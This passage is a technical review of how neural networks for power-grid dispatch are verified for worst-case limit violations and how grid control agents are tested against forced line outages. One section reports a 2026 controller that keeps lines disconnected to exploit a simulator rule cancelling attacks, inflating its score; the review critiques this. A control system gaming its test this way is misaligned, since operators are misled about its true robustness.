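The tester maximises the violation v = d − 0.9z₂ − 80. With b = 0, the load can be at most 82 MW and v at most 2 MW. With b = 1, v equals 0.1d − 6.2, which is largest at the top of the load range, d = 100 MW. The exact maximum violation is therefore 3.8 MW.

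A network with 150 units has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, too many for a solver to try, so it uses branch and bound. It first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and can raise the maximum but never lower it. It then fixes one variable at a time to 0 or 1, and drops a branch once its relaxed maximum falls below a violation already found elsewhere. Throughout the search, the solver keeps a lower bound (the violation at the worst load pattern found so far) and an upper bound (the highest relaxed maximum among the remaining branches). When the two are equal, the solver has found the exact maximum. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still certified, but the true maximum may be far below it.

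### The largest violations on seven grids

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) applied this method to DC dispatch networks for grids of 9 to 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. For each grid, they drew 100,000 load patterns, solved the linear program for each pattern, and used 80 per cent of the results for training and the rest for testing. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 units and predicted the output of every generator except the one at the slack bus. That generator's output is the total load minus the output of the others, so supply always equals demand.

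The networks performed well by the usual measures. The mean error in the settings was below 1 per cent of the generators' ranges on every grid. On the 118-bus grid, which has a maximum load of 4,242 MW, the largest generator violation in a test case averaged 8.2 MW and the largest line violation 1.4 MW. The researchers then compared the worst violation among all 100,000 samples with the maximum found by the solver, which proved in every case that no larger violation existed. The figures below are means over five networks for each grid, in megawatts.

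| Buses | Loads | Generators, worst sample | Generators, solver's maximum | Lines, worst sample | Lines, solver's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

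On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation the solver found was almost seven times the worst one in the samples and about 120 times the test-set average. For lines, the worst violation it found was 33 times the worst in the samples. A violation of 997.8 MW is 23.5 per cent of the grid's maximum load. On the 57-bus grid, however, the solver found no load pattern in the range that would overload a line.

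The slack bus accounts for much of this, because its generator has to compensate for the combined errors in the other generators' settings. The worst generator violation occurred at the slack bus for 18 of the 35 networks, and the worst line violation was on a line connected to it for 24.

The researchers describe these maxima as provable, but one of their shortcuts weakens the proof. To save time, they fixed any unit that stayed on, or stayed off, in all 100,000 samples, which removed more than half of the binary variables. A unit that stayed off in every sample may still switch on at an unsampled load pattern, and the search excludes such patterns. The true maximum could therefore be higher than the figures in the table, and the clean result for the 57-bus lines is uncertain for the same reason. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing only units whose inputs provably keep one sign over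 the whole range, like the first unit in the example above.

On a laptop, narrowing the ranges l and u for each unit took 3.4 minutes on average, and solving the two maximisation problems took another 1.4 minutes.

Venzke and colleagues also asked how much money a network could waste. This is harder to determine because the solver must compare the network's settings with the true optimum at every load pattern, and finding that optimum is itself an optimisation problem. They replaced this inner problem with the equations that any optimum must satisfy, which added more binary variables. On the 118-bus grid, the worst excess cost was 1.6 per cent of the cost of running the grid at full load, against 0.2 per cent in the samples. On the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the solver did not close the optimality gap within three hours. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) addresses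 the same cost question on grids of up to 1,354 buses, with a solver time limit of six hours per problem.

### Why 100,000 samples missed the worst case

With three loads, random sampling came within about a tenth of the maximum. The shortfall generally grew with the number of loads, and probability explains why. If the worst load pattern has each of 99 loads in a particular tenth of its range, say the top tenth, and a tester draws the loads independently and uniformly, the chance that one sample meets all 99 conditions is 10⁻⁹⁹. A typical sample meets about 10 of them, and the best of 100,000 samples would meet about 25. The 10⁻⁹⁹ is only an illustration, because Venzke and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads each load's values evenly over its range. Their method ensures that each load is in its top tenth in 10,000 of the samples, but not that all 99 loads are there in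 the same sample.

The worst inputs lay on the boundary of the load range. Venzke and colleagues showed this by narrowing the solver's search range without changing the networks. When they cut 8 percentage points from each end, so that loads ran from 68 to 92 per cent, every worst-case figure for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell to less than a fifth of its original value. One likely reason is that the network has to extrapolate at the corners of the range, where training data lie only to one side of a point instead of surrounding it as they do in the middle.

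In a random sample of 99 loads, about 20 fall in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges. But the data don't include samples where many loads are all near the particular ends that make the error large.

The researchers therefore propose training the network on a wider range of loads than it will meet in use. This should work well at the lower end. It is harder at the upper end, where an operator most needs the settings to be right, because good behaviour at 100 per cent load requires training above 100 per cent. Venzke and colleagues avoided that region because the linear program often has no solution there, which leaves the network without a right answer to learn.

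How much a corner of the input range matters depends on whether the grid can reach it. All loads could plausibly be near their maximum on a very hot evening, but neighbouring suburbs are unlikely to alternate between 60 and 100 per cent. A worst-case search over the whole range treats both patterns alike. The method accepts any linear constraints on the loads, so a tester could cap the difference between neighbouring loads, or limit the total, and still obtain an exact worst case. Venzke and colleagues constrained each load only to its own range, which makes their figures pessimistic if the worst patterns are unrealistic. Searches without proof, used on other controllers, are easier to restrict to realistic conditions but give no upper bound on how bad the result could be.

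### Bounds for networks that respect AC physics

The exact method requires the problem to be linear once the binary variables are fixed. AC power flow multiplies voltages together, which makes the problem far harder. On a 39-bus grid, the DC version takes minutes to solve. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) reports that, for the AC version on the same grid, the optimality gap for the worst line violation had not closed after five hours.

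Newer tools give up the exact maximum at the outset and compute a ceiling quickly. The best known, CROWN, works by bound propagation. For each ReLU unit whose input can take either sign, it replaces the bend with two straight lines, one that never goes above the unit's output and one that never goes below it. It passes these lines through the layers until it has a single linear function of the loads that lies above the violation everywhere:

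v(d) ≤ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + c

Maximising the right-hand side requires no search, because each load goes to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

In the two-unit example, CROWN needs a line below z₂ = max(d − 82, 0). Any line s(d − 82) with a slope s between 0 and 1 will do, and it gives

v ≤ d − 80 − 0.9s(d − 82)

A common quick rule sets s = 0 when a unit is off over more than half of its input range, as this one is. This gives a ceiling of 20 MW, about five times the true maximum of 3.8 MW. A refinement called α-CROWN improves the slopes step by step. Here it would reach s = 1, which gives a ceiling of exactly 3.8 MW. In a deep network, no choice of slopes is perfect for all loads at once, and loose ranges in one layer make the lines in the next layer looser.

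Splitting the problem removes the remaining slack. If the tester treats d below 82 and d above 82 separately, the second unit is a straight line in each part, and the ceilings are 2 and 3.8 MW. One way to split is to cut the input range into smaller boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the tool processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. This works when there are few inputs, but halving the range of each of 99 loads once would produce 2⁹⁹ boxes. For large networks, β-CROWN splits on whether individual units are on or off, as the exact solver does. An extension called GenBaB also splits the curved functions in AC power flow.

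Given enough time, splitting can determine whether the violation can exceed a given value for a ReLU network. In practice, time often runs out first and the answer is "unknown". In the 2025 competition for such tools, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150 points. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the combined tool, α,β-CROWN, came first of seven. This is evidence of its reliability and general strength, but an operator cannot infer from a ranking how tight the bound will be for a particular grid.

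A grid has hundreds of limits, and checking each one separately takes time. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds a few ReLU layers that compute the largest violation from the network's outputs, so the verification tool only has to bound one number. ReLU layers can do this because the larger of two numbers p and q equals p + max(q − p, 0), and the second term is a ReLU.

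### Training against the bound

A bound that takes one pass to compute is fast enough to use during training. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, added CROWN's ceiling to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = usual loss + Λ × mean of the ceilings on the violations

The weight Λ sets how much the ceilings count. Ordinary training can also penalise violations, but only at the sampled load patterns, whereas the ceiling covers the whole range of loads, including the corners. Gradient descent can lower the ceiling because it varies smoothly enough with the network's weights.

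The researchers compared two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses. The "power network" outputs the active power and voltage setting of each generator, and a conventional power-flow solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. The "voltage network" outputs the voltage at every bus, from which fixed formulas give currents, line flows and generator outputs. The researchers trained the voltage network with no penalties for the first 50 rounds, penalised voltages and currents for the next 250, and added the generator penalties last. The order matters because power is the product of voltage and current, so narrow ranges for those two give a much tighter upper bound on power.

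After training, a binary search using the full α,β-CROWN tool computes the certified bound. At each step, the tool tries to prove that the violation never exceeds a given value. If it succeeds, the certified bound drops to that value. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the search moves to a higher value. The table gives violations of the generators' active-power limits in per unit; on the customary base, 1 pu is 100 MW. "Test" is the largest violation among 5,000 test cases, and "certified" is the bound over the full range of loads.

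| Network | Test, ordinary training | Certified, ordinary training | Test, trained against bound | Certified, trained against bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, 118 buses | 0.00 | 6.06 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| Voltage, 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| Power, 793 buses | 0.00 | 38.86 | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| Voltage, 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The conventionally trained neural network for power on the 118-bus system looked perfect on its test set, but the certified bound on its worst limit violation was 606 MW. Training the network to reduce this bound lowered it to 114 MW. For the voltage network on the 793-bus system, the certified bound fell by a factor of about 800.

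Training the 793-bus voltage network took 28 hours instead of 20, a moderate increase, and the power networks took no longer than before. Accuracy also fell. The voltage network does not guarantee that the power arriving at each bus matches the load there, and on the 793-bus grid the average mismatch at an individual load rose from about 10 per cent to 15 per cent for active power and from 18 per cent to 28 per cent for reactive power. Giraud and colleagues call the effect on accuracy limited, which fits the generation cost and the balance of the grid as a whole but not these local mismatches.

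### Real danger and loose bounds

A certified bound of 3,820 pu corresponds to 382,000 MW, on a grid whose nominal load is 13,218 MW. For the same neural network, the certified voltage violation was 53 pu, or 53 times the normal voltage. No grid could reach such a state, but the method failed to rule it out. The researchers attribute the large bounds to loose approximations of the network's units and to time limits that stopped the branching early (100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones). They add that small reactances amplify errors in the voltage network. On a branch with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu. Any slack in the voltage bounds grows in the same way.

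Each test-set violation in the table is a lower bound on the true maximum, because it is known to occur, and the certified bound is an upper bound. For the ordinary 793-bus voltage network, the true maximum is between 0.75 and 3,820 pu, a range too wide to be of much use to an operator. Training against the bound narrows it to between 0.76 and 4.66 pu. The most informative result is for the 118-bus voltage network, where the range shrank from 1.21–70.98 pu to 1.48–2.32 pu, which means the network's worst breach of a limit is between 148 and 232 MW.

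A smaller upper bound on the worst violation does not prove that a network became safer. The lower bound rose slightly for both voltage networks in the table, so training may have made them easier to verify without reducing their true worst violation. For the 118-bus power network, both certified figures are consistent with a true maximum of zero. A network that an operator can verify is more useful than one whose safety is unknown, but the researchers' claim to have reduced worst-case violations by "one to two orders of magnitude" describes a change in the upper bound. Venzke and colleagues' exact maxima do not have this ambiguity, since each comes with a load pattern that produces it.

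Shrinking the load range helps to show whether a high certified bound reflects a real violation or slack in the method. As the range narrows to a single load pattern, the true worst violation must approach the violation at that pattern, which is normally close to zero. Giraud and colleagues found that the bounds for their power networks fell in this way, with at most 5 per cent of the original violation left. The bounds for the voltage networks stayed high even over tiny ranges. Much of that remaining violation must be slack in the method, because such small ranges contain hardly any inputs that differ from the single load pattern.

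The penalty has a weakness similar to that of average accuracy. It is the mean of the ceilings over all generators, so training can lower it by reducing most ceilings while leaving a few high. In the 118-bus voltage network, more than 70 per cent of the generator limits had certified violations below 0.5 per cent of capacity, but one generator's was 10.8 per cent. Penalising the largest ceiling instead would target the worst violation directly, although each training step would then correct only one component.

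### Which violations can reach the grid

Giraud and colleagues defend their remaining violations by arguing that operators can clamp generator settings to their limits before sending them, whereas voltages and line flows follow from the physics and need stronger guarantees. By that argument, the line-flow results matter most. For the voltage networks, training against the bound reduced the certified line violation from 10.96 pu to zero on the 57-bus grid and from 38.33 to 2.12 pu on the 793-bus grid. The certified voltage violation on the larger grid was still 0.35 pu. Permitted voltages usually span only about 0.1 pu, so a bound of that size offers no practical assurance.

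Clamping also moves the problem to another generator. If the neural network sets a generator's output 100 MW above its limit, the generator at the slack bus supplies the missing 100 MW by default. The slack generator's output is calculated as a remainder rather than set, so it can't be clamped either. The worst generator violation occurred there in about half of Venzke and colleagues' networks. An operator could share the correction among several generators with spare capacity, but that would be a different controller, and the original certificate would not cover the resulting line flows.

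For the power network, the certificate doesn't cover line flows, because an iterative solver computes them and bound propagation needs a fixed formula. The test results give some reason for concern. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line violation among the test cases rose from 1.20 to 1.77 pu after training against the generator bounds, although it fell slightly on the 793-bus grid. However, this design runs a full power flow every time, so an operator sees an overload before acting on the settings and can fall back on a conventional optimiser, which takes longer. The voltage network has no such check unless the operator adds one, and its main attraction is the speed it gains by skipping the power flow. The researchers report speed-ups of 6,780 to 60,397 times for the voltage networks and 40 to 140 times for the power networks.

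### Fixed wiring and the missing outages

In both sets of experiments, loads varied between 60 and 100 per cent and every line stayed in service. A proof over all those loads therefore covers no contingencies, even though it covers infinitely many operating conditions. As the results for the surrogate models showed, a network fitted to the intact grid can be much less accurate once a line is out, and a certificate for the intact grid does not show whether this will happen.

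In earlier work, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) studied networks that classify an operating point as safe or unsafe, where "safe" could mean that the grid withstands any single outage. For a given operating point, they searched all points within a small distance for one that the network would classify differently. If none exists, the label is provably stable in that neighbourhood, though it may still be wrong. A change of label is not necessarily an error, since the neighbourhood may cross the true boundary between safe and unsafe, so the researchers also had to compute the correct label for each point they found. On a 9-bus grid, adding such points to the training data improved both accuracy and robustness. Outages enter this method only through the labels, and the search does not cover them.

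Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, came closer to covering outages by letting the electrical properties of the lines vary as well. They verified graph neural networks on grids of 24, 39 and 118 buses, using small ranges around individual test cases. On the 118-bus grid, with power injections free to vary by 1 per cent, they could prove that 76.8 per cent of the predicted voltages stayed within limits. Letting line properties also vary by 1 per cent lowered the share to 76.6 per cent. However, an outage is a change of 100 per cent in one line, and the method keeps the list of connections fixed. The property they proved is also weak for a power-flow surrogate, because a model that always predicted a normal voltage would satisfy it perfectly while missing every real voltage problem.

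The wiring does change in work by Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*. Their network decides which lines to switch off to reduce the risk of wildfire, a calculation that takes a conventional solver more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. After each decision, an optimiser rearranges generation so that as few customers as possible lose supply. The researchers searched for the loads, line risks and risk weighting that would lead to the most lost load:

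max over inputs [ min over generator settings (load lost) ]

The inner minimisation makes this difficult. The researchers replaced the AC equations with a simpler convex version that can only understate the lost load. They then used duality, a standard technique, to turn the minimisation into an equivalent maximisation, so that a solver could handle both levels at once. On all 12 combinations of grid and network, the search found about 1.2 to 3.6 times as much lost load as the worst of 100 random samples, and the search itself took at most 31 seconds.

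The result proves that the network can cause at least this much lost load, but the researchers leave an upper bound to future work. They also compare it with only 100 samples, whereas Venzke and colleagues used 100,000. The figure doesn't separate the network's mistakes from hard conditions, because the exact calculation might have switched off many of the same lines. Subtracting the load that would be lost under the best switching would isolate the network's share, but the search would then have to include the 15-hour calculation. The outages here are also part of the network's output, whereas a contingency is an outage to which it must respond.

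In the DC model, a dispatch network could in principle be tested across forced outages. Christianson and colleagues' classifier already has a guarantee for a whole list of double outages, because each outage only adds more linear limits. For a dispatch network, losing a line changes the linear formula for the flows but not the network's own inequalities, so a tester could repeat the maximisation for each outage. At the average of 1.4 minutes that Venzke and colleagues report, the 186 single outages of the 118-bus grid would take a little over four hours on a laptop, and the 17,205 double outages about 17 days, or less on several machines at once. Such a test would suit networks trained to choose settings that remain safe after an outage, since plain optimal power flow does not require that.

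The obstacle is more serious for AC networks, because finding the voltages after an outage again requires the iterative solver, which bound propagation cannot handle. Giraud and colleagues propose future work on certified enclosures of the power-flow solution, which are proved ranges for the voltages that the solver would return. Until such ranges exist, testers have to simulate outages one by one to find out how an AC dispatch network performs when lines are lost.

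## Grid control agents tested against forced line outages

Researchers test grid control agents in episodes, which are simulated periods of operation that end at a time limit or a blackout. A single decision is hard to judge by itself because a poor switching action in the morning can overload a line at noon, or may do no harm if the agent reverses it five minutes later.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) gives an example of how agreement on single decisions can be a poor guide to performance over whole episodes. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural network to switch equipment on a 14-bus grid by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. They then trained a decision tree and a random forest (a collection of 100 trees) to copy the network's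 choices. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78 per cent of test states and the forest in only 63 per cent. Yet the tree and the forest each completed 59 out of 100 three-week episodes, while the network completed 37 and a program that never acts completed 3. Ranking the network and its two copies by agreement on single states would therefore have given the wrong order. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network did worse because it chooses partly at random and so sometimes takes a poor action, whereas the copies always take their top choice.

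### The simulator and its rules

Most research on such agents uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, and the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions built on it. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which drew more than 300 participants. Each episode covered one week in five-minute steps, or 2,016 decisions. At each step the agent received the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line and the production and consumption at every node. It could simulate an action on the current state before taking it, but it did not know future loads or outages.

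The agent can switch equipment or change the output of generators. Switching means connecting or disconnecting a line, or moving lines, generators and loads between the two busbars of a substation. Splitting a substation between its busbars turns one node of the graph into two and sends power along different routes. Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of options is enormous. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 possible rearrangements for a substation where seven elements meet, and more than 65,000 for some single substations on larger grids. The options for changing generator output are simpler to search, but using them costs money.

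The simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded for too long. In the 2026 edition, a line can stay overloaded for three consecutive steps, but a line loaded to more than twice its limit disconnects at once. After acting on a line or substation, the agent must wait before acting on it again. The episode ends early if some customers lose supply or if the simulator finds no solution to the power-flow equations.

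The 2020 score for each week ran from −100 to 100:

- −100 for a blackout at the start
- 0 for the result of an agent that does nothing
- 80 for completing the week
- up to 100 for also reducing operating costs

The final score was the mean over 24 weeks, two from each month. No agent earned any of the last 20 points, so 80 was the practical maximum.

### An opponent that disconnects lines

For the robustness track of that competition, the organisers added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, explain its design. The track used a part of the 118-bus grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. Once in every 24 hours, at a random moment, the opponent disconnected one line for four hours. It chose among ten lines with probabilities

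Pr(line i) ∝ ρᵢ / αᵢ

where ρᵢ is the line's current as a share of its thermal limit and αᵢ is the average of that share over time. A line carrying unusually much power was therefore more likely to go, but the busiest lines did not absorb all the attacks. The ten were lines that also went out for planned maintenance. Omnes and colleagues limited the opponent to them so that the competition would not be too difficult.

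An N-1 check of all 59 lines at every step would take about 119,000 outage calculations per week, while the opponent produces seven outages. The opponent attacks only 10 of the lines and never a generator. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must already be able to absorb an outage when it happens. Testing with the opponent measures what happens after the agent has had time to respond, so an agent can pass even if an outage overloads the grid, provided it clears the overload before the protective equipment acts.

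Omnes and colleagues did not train their opponent to find an agent's weak points, because they lacked a varied set of reliable agents to train it against. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trained an opponent to find weak points in competition agents, a form of adaptive search for failures, and then retrained an agent against the learned attacks.

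### Scores with and without the opponent

An agent from the Chinese company Baidu won the robustness track with 59.26 points, followed by Huawei with 46.89 and State Grid of China with 44.62. To measure the opponent's effect, Omnes and colleagues reran these agents on that track and on an earlier 2020 competition that differed mainly in having no opponent. They also ran a Baidu agent from the earlier competition that had never trained against forced outages.

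| Agent | Score, no opponent | Score, with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, robustness track | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid of China | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Baidu, earlier agent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Only reconnects lines | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The State Grid agent is the best of the six without the opponent but trails the winner by 16 points with it. As with the small ResNet on the 118-bus grid, a developer who tested only ordinary operation would have chosen the wrong model. The earlier Baidu agent loses two thirds of its score when the opponent is present. The results suggest that training against outages helps, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong agent from the earlier competition. The newer agents may have been better for other reasons, since they also scored higher without the opponent.

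The winner's mean score of 59 includes points from weeks it did not complete, because the score gives credit for postponing a blackout. Marot and colleagues report that every agent failed in the same nine of the 24 weeks. If the winner completed all of the other 15, those weeks contributed 15 × 80 / 24 = 50 points to its mean, so at least nine points came from weeks that ended in a blackout.

Marot and colleagues later examined the nine lost weeks. Four seemed difficult but solvable by switching alone, three would also have needed changes in generation, and two looked nearly impossible with the actions available. In one of those two, a week in December, the opponent disconnected a heavily used high-voltage line at six in the morning. Only the Baidu agent survived the outage. It took 20 actions in four hours, some in coordinated sequences that the organisers thought human operators could not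 have worked out. It then failed on a later outage that they thought a human could probably have handled. A single score for that week would reflect the agent's success on the first outage but would not show how it failed on the second.

### Preparation before an outage

Omnes and colleagues also ran a test closer to the N-1 criterion. They let the agents operate the 24 weeks without an opponent and, at every step, simulated the loss of each of the ten lines to check whether any other line would overload. They scored each simulated outage 1 if it was safe and 0 if it caused an overload. They then combined the ten scores into a weighted sum, with exponentially decreasing weights that put 95 per cent of the total weight on the worst fifth of the lines. A single dangerous outage therefore removes more than three quarters of the maximum score. This makes the measure close to a worst case over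 the ten lines, although the researchers averaged it over time.

The winning agent did best by a clear margin. The Huawei and State Grid agents did about as well as the simple rule that only reconnects lines, although they scored roughly four to five times as high in the competition. Omnes and colleagues think these agents rely on repairing the grid after an outage, which this measure does not count. Both preparation and repair matter to an operator, since a grid that is unprepared for an outage depends on a correct response within minutes every time. An agent's episode score does not show whether it keeps the grid prepared for outages or repairs it afterward.

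In the same experiment, Omnes and colleagues plotted the probability that losing each of the ten lines would cause an overload, which is the experiment's most useful result for judging individual contingencies. This probability was lower under the winning agent than under the reconnection rule for every line, so the agent's advantage did not come from a few easy outages. The plot does not show how often each outage ended in a blackout after the agent responded.

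### Larger grids and newer agents

Marchesini and colleagues built RL2Grid to give researchers a common set of tasks, with month-long episodes and standard lists of actions. They tested widely used reinforcement-learning methods at the easiest level, which has 50 switching actions, and scored them by the share of the month that the grid survived, averaged over episodes. The best combination reached 0.99 on the 14-bus grid, which has no opponent, but no method exceeded 0.29 on the 36-substation grid with an opponent.

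The 118-bus results do not support blaming the opponent for this drop. The best survival on that grid was 0.19 without an opponent and 0.28 with one. The version with the opponent also has batteries, so the comparison is not clean, but the size of the grid alone is evidently enough to make these methods fail. Much of the success on 14 buses came from a simple rule that tells the agent to do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit. The rule raised survival from 0.74 to 0.99 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and from 0.07 to 0.86 for another method.

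Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tried to use physics to narrow the choice of actions. They trained a graph neural network to predict the highest line loading one step after each action. When the grid is under stress, their agent keeps only the 512 actions with the lowest predicted loading, out of 73,357, and a learned policy that also favors low-risk actions chooses among them. On the 14-bus grid, the agent survived all 2,017 steps of every test week. On the 118-bus grid, where the opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, one in each region, it lasted 435 steps on average, or about a day and a half. Plain PPO lasted 113 steps. LJN, an agent adapted from the winner of the 2023 competition and restricted to switching, lasted 718, still far short of a full week. These averages are rough because there were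 only five test weeks.

Other agents look further ahead. AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts this approach to switching. Its best agent survived 98.43 per cent of the steps in four-week episodes, against 10.5 per cent for doing nothing. The test used the 14-bus grid from the 2019 competition, before the opponent was introduced, so the result is evidence about congestion and not about forced outages. The figure is also a share of steps, not episodes. The share of episodes that failed would be about 1.6 per cent if every failure came at the very start, about 3 per cent if failures came halfway through on average, and higher if they came later.

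Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, point out that most papers report only a score and sometimes survival, and seldom show where an agent falls short. They ran three agents, one of which did nothing, on 1,662 weeks of the 118-bus grid with ten random seeds each. About 40,000 of the nearly 50,000 runs failed. They grouped the failures by the state of the grid just beforehand. In the largest group, 39 per cent of failures, an average of more than five substations were away from their starting layout. In the next largest, 30 per cent, nearly four lines were out of service. This grouping is far more informative than a mean score, but it describes only the grid's state just before failure, and an operator would also need to know which outage started the failure.

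### The 2026 rollout controller

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller entered in the 2026 competition that has no learned decision rule. The task is to operate a 118-bus grid with 186 lines for one week. An opponent can disconnect any of 22 lines in three regions, one line per region at a time. Outages last two hours on average and are nominally 32 hours apart in each region. Within a region, the opponent is four times as likely to target the most heavily loaded line as the least loaded.

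When the grid is under stress, the controller draws up a list of candidate actions from a library of substation layouts, quick linear estimates and an optimiser for generation. It then simulates each candidate for two steps, or ten minutes, assuming that it does nothing further. This kind of forward simulation is called a rollout. Each simulated state receives a cost:

cost = −Σ (1 − ρ)² over lines below their limit + 200 Σ k(ρ − 1)² over overloaded lines

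Here ρ is a line's loading as a share of its limit, and k rises from 1 to 4 as an overloaded line approaches automatic disconnection. The controller takes the worse of the two steps, adds small penalties for wasted renewable power and changed generation, and picks the action with the lowest total. It also has rules for preparing for planned outages and for checking some actions over eight steps.

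The controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, with a score of 64.39. In the earlier validation phase it completed fewer weeks (184) but scored higher (72.93), and Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not found out why. To measure what each part contributed, they removed the parts one at a time and reran the controller on the same 764 weeks with the same random seeds. "Lost" counts the weeks the controller completed only with the part in place, and "gained" counts those it completed only without the part.

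| Controller | Completed | Lost | Gained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | | | |
| Without the existing optimiser (OptimCVXPY) | 631 | 89 | 14 | < 10⁻¹³ |
| Without holding lines open | 679 | 60 | 33 | 0.007 |
| Without the new dispatch program | 682 | 43 | 19 | 0.003 |
| Without the eight-step check | 688 | 34 | 16 | 0.015 |
| Without preparation for planned outages | 689 | 23 | 6 | 0.002 |
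| Without extra substation layouts | 689 | 42 | 25 | 0.050 |
| Without keeping generators able to reduce output | 697 | 34 | 25 | 0.30 |
| Without planned outages in the dispatch program | 700 | 11 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Without line openings from linear estimates | 702 | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| Does nothing | 152 | | | |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | | | |
| Existing optimiser alone | 70 | | | |

The new dispatch program raised the number of completed weeks by 24. The columns for gained and lost weeks show that the controller completed 43 weeks it had previously failed, but failed 19 others that it used to complete. A change can therefore improve the average and still introduce new failures.

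The part of the controller that holds lines open exploits a simulator rule that cancels the opponent's attack in a region if any attackable line there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever loading permits. It faced 62 attacks over the 764 weeks, compared with 2,378 when the researchers stopped it from opening these lines. They state that the figures measure exposure to attacks, not the ability to withstand them.

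The 706 completed weeks are therefore weak evidence of robustness to forced outages. The version without the trick provides better evidence, since it completed 679 weeks, or 89 per cent, while facing about three attacks per week. The same rule distorts the results of the simple baselines. An agent that reconnects lines, as an operator normally would, completed fewer weeks than one that does nothing, and it faced nearly three times as many attacks because each reconnection made its region attackable again. The rule is unrealistic because a storm can still hit a region where a line is already down. The organisers could close the loophole by having the opponent choose another line instead of cancelling the attack.

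### What mean survival hides

Suppose an opponent takes out one of ten lines each day, with equal probability. Agent A handles the loss of nine of the lines every time but always suffers a blackout when the tenth is lost. Agent B has a one in ten chance of failing whichever line is lost. Both fail on a tenth of attacks, so both complete about 48 per cent of weeks and survive about 71 per cent of a week on average. With agent A, the operator can have a fixed rule or a human take over whenever the tenth line is lost or at risk, but this does not work for agent B because its failures are not tied to a particular line.

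A table of outcomes by line would distinguish the two, but the existing tests include few trials for each line. The 2020 robustness track had at most 168 attacks over its 24 weeks, or about 17 per line. Even if an agent survived all 17 attacks on a line, its true failure rate for that line could be as high as 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent that collapses early also faces fewer attacks, so the tests provide the least evidence about how the weakest agents handle later outages.

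Marchesini and colleagues propose that future environments replace random opponents with either an exhaustive set of single failures or adversaries tailored to the agent under test. An exhaustive test is feasible. Forcing each of the 186 lines out once in each of the 208 weeks of the 2026 competition would take 38,688 runs. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller used about 84 seconds of computing time per week in the validation phase, so running full weeks would take about 37 days on one machine. Starting each run from a saved state and stopping it 24 hours after the outage would reduce this to about five days, not counting the simulator's own time. A tester would still have to choose the hour of the outage. A time of high load is the obvious choice, since almost all the lost weeks of 2020 were in winter.

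Test results should list how many blackouts follow the forced outage of each line, starting with the worst lines, and then give the mean. They should list runs that end because the power-flow solver finds no solution separately, since these may reflect a real collapse or a numerical failure.

### Learned agents against optimisation and rules

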